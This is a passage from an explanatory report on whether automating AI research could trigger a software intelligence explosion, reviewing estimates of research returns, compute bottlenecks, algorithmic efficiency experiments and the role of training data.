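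The estimate for the initial jump rests largely on researchers' guesses. When five of them were asked directly how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the separate sources of speed-up and multiplied them, the average was 14. The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. Forethought estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, then adds further gains by what it calls "a fair amount of guesswork".

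The simulation also gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump. This follows directly from the range chosen for *r*, 0.4 to 3.6, because about 58% of that range lies above 1 when each doubling of *r* is equally likely. The simulation also assumes that ρ is exactly zero. If ρ were −0.2, a 900-fold increase in thinking would speed up research about tenfold instead of thirtyfold, and further acceleration would require an *r* of almost 5 before any reduction for fixed compute. This change would weaken the forecast of a large jump much less than the forecast of a rising growth rate.

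### Loops that strengthen each other

Chips also improve within a short time. Two feedback loops, one through better chips and one through better AI design, can together make progress accelerate even when each is too weak to do so alone.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of new software improvements by 0.8%. The rate has to rise by more than 1% for growth to accelerate, so growth from software alone slows down. Suppose the same is true of chip design. But chips that are 1% better also speed up software research by 0.3%, and better software speeds up chip research by the same amount. When both technologies are 1% better, improvements in each arrive 1.1% faster, and growth in both accelerates.

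*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth with any number of connected research fields. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other fields lead to infinite growth within six years.

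The infinity mainly reflects the model's lack of physical limits. The 5% is more interesting because it suggests that even a small contribution from AI to chips and other technologies could turn a fading software loop into an accelerating one. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That speed is an assumption, and many of the tasks outside software involve laboratories and factories.

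Other economists put less weight on research. In a review of what would happen if AI could do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise economic growth, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it without automated production. This fits the odds in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65% and chip production about 80%. The loops with higher odds would also take longer to start. These odds are judgements, not simulation results.

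### When extra copies are not enough

Most of these models count AI researchers as interchangeable units of labour. Tadepalli objects to this and instead divides research into many interdependent tasks. An explosion then requires fast enough improvement in both *capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, when AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research at most about six times as productive as it would be with human staff alone. When AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

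Each condition has its own version of *r*, which must be above 1. For the efficiency condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. These are continuous rates, so 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year. The 0.92 is pooled from four estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

There is no list of AI research tasks to count, so for capability Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes half the time. It doubled about every 131 days after 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Crediting 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more compute gives 3.45 for the capability version of *r*.

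That figure is probably too high. Taken literally, it implies that AI has been taking over about 92% of the remaining human-only research work every year, including the work it took over because of more compute. The calculation treats a set of test tasks as a sample of real research. Long tasks are expensive to design and time, so a test set is likely to contain too few of them, which makes the human share seem to shrink faster than it does.

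To allow for errors in the inputs, Tadepalli draws 200,000 combinations of values from their plausible ranges. Both conditions hold in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of combinations. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth leads to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

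The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so meeting both conditions might still not be enough for an explosion. On the other hand, it treats outstanding work on a task as equivalent to ordinary work done with fewer resources, so it captures little of the benefit of an AI that chooses research directions better than any person could.

### Testing the condition on current systems

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for how people, AI and chips combine. They follow an improvement around the software loop and ask whether it comes back larger. Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1:

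(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to efficiency) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Across models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.72) goes with a gain of about 6.5 points. They assume that making algorithms 2.72 times as efficient has the same effect. They set the returns to research at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year.

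Suppose algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient and AI gains 6.5 points. With returns of 1, research effort must also rise by a factor of 2.72 to keep the pace steady. The natural log of 2.72 is 1, so each point must raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

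No one has measured that effect directly. As a substitute, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, well below 15%. Reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain.

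The fourfold gain is very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own assessments. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4%. The engineers were also using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and writing code faster speeds up only part of research. All of this makes the feedback loop look even weaker.

But an average over 16 points can understate recent gains. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

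The threshold is also uncertain. Tripling is only one published estimate of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold. If growth is tenfold and research inputs still triple, the returns rise to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for acceleration. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows what share of its research spending this was. The 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute does, which experiments with algorithms at different scales call into question.

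Another way to estimate the missing response is to work out how many extra copies of an AI would match a gain in its ability. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having about 15–30% more AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, the effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For the overall effect to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half, even at the top of the range, and no company has published its share.

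## Statistics on past research in chips and AI

The growth models depend most on the returns to research (*r*) and on how well thinking can substitute for compute. Economists have estimated both for human researchers by comparing the effort put into a technology with how fast it improved, but nobody can measure either for AI researchers that don't exist yet.

### Chips

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found research effort rising and research productivity falling across the industries, products and firms they studied. For example, doubling chip density on the schedule of Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

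Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a general pay rise doesn't look like extra research. This adjustment is imperfect, because a company that hires thousands more people may have to accept less able ones.

Spread over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, an eighteenfold rise in effort is about 6.7% a year, as a continuous rate. A doubling of density every two years is about 34.7%. Dividing one by the other gives

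*r* = (ln 2 / 2) / (ln 18 / 43) ≈ 0.347 / 0.067 ≈ 5.2

So density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. (The 5.3 in the previous section came from rounding *k* to 1.14.) Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures for the cost of computing power: about 7 for hardware historically and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. It says both may be somewhat too high.

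An *r* of 5 would make growth explosive if research were the only input to better chips and doubling chip density doubled the research. Each doubling of density would then take 57% as long as the last. If the first took two years, all the later ones together would take another two years and eight months.

Neither condition holds. The calculation attributes all gains in chip density to the counted researchers, including gains from better manufacturing equipment and discoveries in neighbouring fields. If equipment makes up half of the research input and stays fixed while thinking grows, *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, even when thinking can replace equipment fairly easily. Chips would still meet that requirement. If thinking is harder to substitute for equipment, the requirement can rise to 17 or more, as in the table of elasticities above, and chips would fall far short of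 it.

Doubling the density of chips also need not double their capacity for research. If memory and heat limited the gain in AI work to 40%, that would be about half a doubling, and the *r* that matters for the loop would fall from 5.2 to 2.6. The estimate also averages over four decades, so it doesn't capture the effect of factory delays of a few months. Such delays hardly mattered when a doubling took two years, but they would matter a great deal if it took two weeks.

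### When effort and technology rise together

A more basic problem with dividing one growth rate by another is that the result is meaningful only if the research caused the progress, and smooth trends can't show that it did.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested this on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy. These figures measure technology by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an *r* of about 0.27. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full equation, with random variation added, and got 0.25, which seems to confirm the first estimate.

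But the fit was hardly better than one in which research had no effect. The two series were so closely correlated (0.974) that 66 years of data gave about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the fits implied that extra research slows progress. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must believe it for other reasons. They add that a similar criticism applies to the other fields Bloom and colleagues examined, including chips.

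Research contributes to improvements in chips, but the smooth growth in chip density doesn't show how much. Money, equipment and scientific knowledge all grew over the same decades, so the trend is compatible with many different estimates of how much each contributed.

The choice of technologies may matter too. Bloom and colleagues say they wanted to include more cases but often couldn't construct a matching series for research effort. The price of light would have been a good case, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and the team didn't know how to count all the relevant research. AI has the same difficulty, because a count of machine learning researchers leaves out the chip designers whose work made larger experiments affordable.

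Erdil and colleagues found better data in computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other on a shared network of computers. The researchers used the daily number of tests as the input. For the output, they converted gains in playing strength into the speed-up that would have produced the same gain, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They had 255 observations of efficiency, and the two series moved differently enough for them to tell their effects apart.

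Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. The full model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division works when both series have settled into steady growth, which Stockfish's had not, according to this model. In the long run, testing that grows by 23% a year would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the fast gains of the past decade would fade. The same error could affect estimates for AI, where simple division is common and nobody knows whether growth has settled.

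The chess result is the best-supported estimate for any kind of software. It falls just below the threshold of 1, but the standard error is too large to exclude a value above it. Because the input is the number of experiments rather than people, the result is better evidence of what happens when compute for testing grows than of what a larger workforce could do with fixed compute. Erdil and colleagues also warn that volunteers might run more tests when the program is improving quickly, in which case progress would partly drive the testing.

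### Other kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for how fast efficiency had improved. They used the number of people publishing papers on the subject as the input. The equation has many solutions when there is only one observation, so they started with values of *r* from 0.03 to 37.5 and narrowed the range to those that fitted.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors per year | *r* by simple division | *r*, central estimate | 90% range |
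|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

(The growth in authors follows from the other columns. Logic solvers are programs that look for values that make a long logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.)

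All four central estimates are above 1, which supports the idea of a software explosion. Only the estimate for logic solvers is clearly above 1, and it has the weakest source. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a study's statement that algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as hardware did. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, measures how much data the program needs, not how much compute.

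Computer vision is the closest of the four to today's AI, and its result depends heavily on which of two respectable measurements of efficiency is used. The nine-month doubling comes from Epoch AI. OpenAI had measured the same kind of progress by fixing a level of accuracy and recording the least training compute needed to reach it. That compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. If the number of authors grew at the same rate in both periods, simple division with OpenAI's figure gives an *r* of 0.8, which implies a slowdown, instead of 1.5, which implies an explosion.

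The number of researchers is just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues point out that "chess researchers" could mean the few people working on leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group starts with almost no one and usually grows faster. Frontier AI is an extreme case, because one could count the staff of a few companies, everyone who publishes on language models, or all machine learning researchers. Choosing a faster-growing group gives a lower estimate of *r*.

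Forethought also estimates *r* from algorithms in general. The median improvement across many families of algorithms was 28% a year for problems with large amounts of data, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of about 4. Forethought advises being especially cautious about this estimate. Another reason for caution is that close to half of the families had hardly improved at all, so if a few more had been like them, the median, and with it *r*, would have been close to zero.

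### How fast AI algorithms improve

These fields do not include language models, which are the most likely basis for an AI that does research. Forethought puts the most weight on an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This means algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, close to the "three times a year" that many sources use. The 95% range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year.

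Higher estimates usually count more kinds of improvement. Epoch AI's figure covers training up to the basic model, but not later work such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), better prompts, and scaffolding (ordinary software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). A single such technique has often improved performance on particular tasks as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as about a hundred times would.

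Another approach uses prices. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the amount of text a dollar buys from a model of fixed ability has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins account for part of that, but Forethought thinks most of it came from software. Forethought takes the midpoint of eight months and about four, and assumes a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, for both training and running models. The published estimates for training that Cunningham and colleagues list go up to tenfold a year.

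Here is what simple division gives for *r* at several of these rates, depending on how fast research effort grew:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effort grows 1.5-fold a year | Effort doubles | Effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year (14-month doubling) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2.8-fold (8 months) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4-fold (6 months) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold (3.6 months) | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

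Reasonable choices of row and column can put *r* almost anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 6, and the column matters as much as the row. If research inputs triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, or staff grows about 2.4-fold, as Tadepalli assumes, *r* is comfortably above 1 only if efficiency grows faster than the usual estimate of threefold a year.

High rates also shouldn't be paired with low growth in effort unless both cover the same work. A tenfold rate that includes prompts and scaffolding has to be compared with the growth in effort by everyone who works on them, including people outside the AI companies. Otherwise some of the output has no matching input, and *r* comes out too high.

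There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Erdil and colleagues note that an innovation can save a larger share of compute on big problems than on small ones, and that progress can be much faster on a narrow test than on a broad one. An accurate estimate for training the largest models might therefore still be a poor guide to small experiments.

### From returns to the chance of an explosion

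In an article for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use these figures to assess the software loop. They start from the *r* of 1.4 for computer vision and mention preliminary work at Epoch AI suggesting that returns for language models are at least as high. They then raise the estimate in two ways.

Improvements after training multiply those made during training. If one team halves the cost of training a model and another gets twice as much work out of the finished model, the combined gain is fourfold. Methods that let a model produce text faster multiply the gains in the same way. Forethought thinks counting such gains could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.

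Counting new abilities could raise *r* by another factor of two. Efficiency measures track how little compute a system needs to do what earlier systems did, but most of the value of recent AI came from doing things that earlier systems couldn't. Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's useful thinking as doubling efficiency would. This gives an *r* of about 1 to 4.

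The second adjustment is sensible in principle, but no data support the factor of two. It may also overlap with the efficiency estimates. A developer can use a better training method to get the same ability from less compute or a new ability from the same compute, so counting both effects would count the method twice.

Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made these gains while their supply of compute was growing. With a fixed number of chips, they could run fewer new experiments. They would also lose a source of easy discoveries, since each increase in scale let people try algorithms that nobody had been able to use before. Some reduction seems right, but experiments are needed to find out how much past gains depended on growing scale.

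From this, Forethought concludes that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if compute stays fixed and people don't intervene, but it gives no percentage. If each doubling of *r* between 0.5 and 2 is equally likely, *r* has a 50% chance of exceeding 1. So the summary's claim that software "likely" improves faster than the research behind it grows applies to the estimate before it was reduced for fixed compute. After that reduction, the chance of an explosion is closer to even.

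Software could still improve greatly within a year if *r* is below 1. If AI researchers bring the first doubling of software efficiency down to one month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Five doublings would still fit into about 300 days, making software roughly 30 times as efficient. Forethought compares this to the current yearly growth in the capacity of the best AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

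Returns fall as software approaches its physical limits, so past data can only show that *r* was above 1 for the kind of progress people have already made. Forethought infers that an explosion is more likely if researchers automate their work soon, before returns have fallen much. This seems right, but it depends on the limits being far away, and past data can't show where they are.

### What AI companies buy

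The reduction for fixed compute could be much larger or smaller than Forethought's factor of two, depending on how well thinking can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate this from AI companies' records. Earlier arguments relied on figures from manufacturing.

Their method uses the fact that a company trying to keep its costs down will buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Let *K* be the compute a company uses for research, *L* its staff, *w* the wage and *p* the price of compute. With the constant-elasticity formula, the cheapest mix satisfies

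ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff and the company responds by using 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2. If it doesn't change the mix at all, σ is zero, meaning that the company needs its researchers and its compute in fixed proportions.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The analysis has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods listed add up to only 25. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu estimated the price of compute by matching each company with the chips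 it was probably renting.

Compute per employee rose much faster than wages rose relative to compute prices, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, thinking could replace compute without limit, so the bottleneck would disappear. But Whitfill and Wu also estimated a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs and counts how many of these a company can run. The elasticity then drops to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, any number of extra AI researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

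### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

A hypothetical company shows how this can happen. It starts by spending equal amounts on salaries and research compute. A few years later, the price of compute has halved and the company spends twice as much on it, while its staff and wages haven't changed. Compute per employee has doubled twice, to four times its original level, while the price of compute relative to wages has halved once, so the elasticity is 2.

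If the largest training runs have also become four times as big, a near-frontier experiment needs four times the compute at half the price per unit, so it costs twice as much as before. The company has four times the compute, so it can run exactly as many of these experiments as it used to, with the same number of staff. The relative price of experiments has doubled but the ratio of experiments to staff hasn't changed, so the elasticity is zero.

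In both descriptions, the company spends a growing share of its money on compute. If that share grows while a unit of compute gets cheaper, the company must be replacing people with compute. If it grows while an experiment gets more expensive, the company must be unable to do without the experiment. The data don't show which description is right, because that depends on what researchers learn from a small experiment, which the companies' spending records don't measure.

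Whitfill and Wu give one argument for the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, including the size of training runs in the calculation shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes the estimate completely. They had no independent data on research compute, which weakens this evidence. They set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year, so any error in the training figures appears on both sides of the equation. This can push the estimated effect of prices towards zero even when the true effect is large.

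Because the ratio is fixed, the number of frontier experiments a company could run also never changes in the data, so the second estimate reflects only changes in headcount and prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Their ratio of one-third comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took about nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two ratios differ 27-fold, although some of the gap may come from different definitions of training. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but there is little reason to expect that of companies that changed so much.

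The estimates for other samples and methods are as follows:

| Version of the analysis | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict what companies pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

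Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. It uses raw compute with prices calculated differently, and an elasticity below 1 makes thinking and compute complements, so the bottleneck returns. The estimate from 2020 onwards is 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the true value could also be on either side of 1. The frontier estimates are more stable, but they all depend on the fixed ratio.

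### Counting better algorithms as cheaper compute

Both versions measure compute in raw calculations. But if algorithms get twice as efficient, each calculation can do twice as much research. Useful compute has therefore become cheaper than chip rental prices imply, and correcting for this changes the raw-compute estimate.

If wages rise 1.35-fold a year relative to the price of a calculation, an elasticity of 2.58 means that compute per employee grows about 2.2-fold a year. If algorithms also double in efficiency every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, useful compute per employee grows 6.1-fold a year, and wages rise 3.8-fold relative to the price of useful compute. The elasticity is then the ratio of the logarithms, ln 6.1 / ln 3.8, or about 1.35.

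The correction always moves the estimate closer to 1 but never past it. So thinking and compute remain substitutes, but much weaker ones than an estimate of 2.58 would imply. The frontier-experiment version doesn't change, because better algorithms don't affect how many near-frontier experiments a company can run.

This matters for the software loop as well as for the estimate because, as Forethought notes, efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so researchers with fixed chips can run more of them. If doubling software efficiency gives a company twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, both inputs to research double together, and it hardly matters how well one can replace the other. Progress then accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, and the reduction for fixed compute would mostly disappear.

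That is probably too optimistic, since the methods that make finished models cheaper to run may do much less to cut the cost of training experiments, and the slower-growing input would hold back the other. It also requires that experiments of a fixed size remain useful. A company could stop making its models larger and use every gain in efficiency to run more experiments at the old size, at least for a while. But if the next discovery only works in larger models, the company would have to go back to a few expensive runs.

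### People as stand-ins for AI researchers

Even with perfect records, these four companies went through the opposite of the change expected in an intelligence explosion. Compute became cheap relative to people, and companies gave each employee more of it. Automated research would make research labor cheap relative to compute and leave each researcher with far less compute. The gains from adding chips to a team that has few of them may therefore be a poor guide to the gains from a thousand times more thinking with the same chips.

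Hiring more researchers also differs from having smarter or faster ones, as Forethought argued about data from other industries. Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't capture this difference because it treats all labour as equal in quality. If the difference is large, even an accurate elasticity for human staff would overstate the bottleneck for AI.

The estimates of *r* for computer vision and other fields include the benefit of new researchers' varied training and ideas. If copies of one model are less varied, adding them would speed up research less than adding the same number of people would.

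More years of the same records would help only a little, because people, compute and spending will probably continue to rise together. Separating their effects requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Whitfill and Wu plan to do this in randomised trials, which could measure how much progress researchers make when only their compute increases.

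## Experiments on algorithms and compute

Experiments can separate the effect of better ideas from that of more computing power, for example by training old and new designs with the same compute. For a software feedback loop to work on a fixed stock of chips, researchers must find better algorithms without larger experiments, and those algorithms must improve results without larger training runs. The most careful experiments so far concern the second requirement.

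### Removing a decade of innovations

By one widely used estimate, language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain. They trained small models, changed or removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token). The innovations included methods for tracking word order, keeping the numbers inside the network in a workable range, and adjusting the parameters during training. Most of the innovations each reduced the compute needed by less than half.

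The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the designs of 2012, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations not tested in the experiments, such as better datasets, brings the total to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year over 11 years. The estimate that the experiments were meant to explain is almost 300 times as large as that total.

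Gundlach and colleagues think most of the gap comes from scale. Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, processes many tokens at once. The researchers trained both kinds in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

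The gap widens because extra compute helps a Transformer more. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−*a*</sup> for an LSTM and *C*<sup>−*b*</sup> for a Transformer, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. Leaving out constants, a Transformer matches an LSTM trained with compute *C* by using only *C*<sup>*a*/*b*</sup>, so it reduces the compute needed by a factor of

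*C* / *C*<sup>*a*/*b*</sup> = *C*<sup>1 − *a*/*b*</sup>

If *a*/*b* were 0.6, for example, a thousand times more compute would make the same invention about 16 times as valuable.

The other innovation that depended on scale was a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the compute used in the largest typical training runs of 2023. At that scale, they credit the Transformer with a 352-fold gain, the better division of compute with 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted with 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote slightly different figures from the same research, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

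The frontier figure is much less certain than the small-scale one. The experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and below 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs, so the frontier figure depends on the curves holding over another five factors of ten. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses in a 2026 review of software progress, implied a total gain of over 20,000 at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The larger scale accounts for only part of the difference. Hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers. Still, the Transformer and the better division of compute account for most of the gain even when Gundlach and colleagues make the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller.

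The result also implies that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same design of Transformer on more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but its advantage over a plainer Transformer stays at twofold, so measured against that baseline there is no progress. Using the 63% figure in a growth model counts gains from buying chips as gains from research.

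### When better algorithms stop paying

The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic quality *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which algorithms work only as well as the compute allows:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Algorithms (*A*) | Compute (*T*) | Capability if it equals *A* × *T* | Capability if it equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
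|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Between the second and third rows, researchers make their algorithms ten times better, but capability doesn't rise. The company then buys ten times as much compute in the fourth row, and capability rises a hundredfold. An economist who measured algorithmic progress by dividing capability by compute would see efficiency rise from 100 to 1,000 in this step, although the algorithms hadn't changed. In such a world, a brilliant AI workforce on fixed chips would soon stop making progress, and no one could have predicted this from the historical estimates of *r*.

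Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that growing compute may have led researchers to find algorithms that suit large training runs. A company that expects ten times as many chips in two years has little reason to spend those years perfecting small runs. If compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would instead look for algorithms that get more out of the chips they already have.

This is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. Cunningham and colleagues note in passing that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above the 1.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues imply for small models. But GPT-2 was much larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and some of the savings came from techniques that companies had developed for larger models, so the figure doesn't show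 what researchers could have done if compute had stopped growing everywhere.

The toy model is also more pessimistic than the experimental results, in which gains at small scale were slower but didn't stop. And a software loop would start with today's chips, on which the Transformer's advantage is already large. The company would keep that advantage and lose only the further gains from larger runs.

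### Better algorithms or better data

Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because much of the gain may come from data. Its review collects estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, with error ranges that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the gain is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess covers the training that turns a basic model into a finished product, which the estimates of around threefold do not.

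If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain, so Epoch suspects that most software progress comes from better data, though it gives no percentage. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the data heavily, add text written by other models, and pay suppliers billions of dollars for data and practice tasks.

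One way to improve data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, which would help a company run more AI researchers, but by itself it doesn't produce a model more capable than the best teacher.

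People disagree on how a large role for data would affect the software loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, thought it could make an explosion less likely. Epoch's later review suggests that AI systems might build better practice tasks for each other, so data could keep improving even with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering data to give a one-time gain but think AI could help produce data for later training. The case for AI improving its own training data is strongest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is weaker for judging which research problems are worth pursuing, since someone has to wait for the results.

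Better data also explains why, as Epoch notes, models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. That improvement is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the compute bottleneck.

Epoch thinks its higher estimate of the pace of software progress makes an explosion more likely, while the dependence on scale makes it less likely. Overall, it considers an explosion less likely than it used to, and gives about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a year. That estimate is a judgement, as is Davidson's range of 10–40% for a similar event.

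### What discoveries cost

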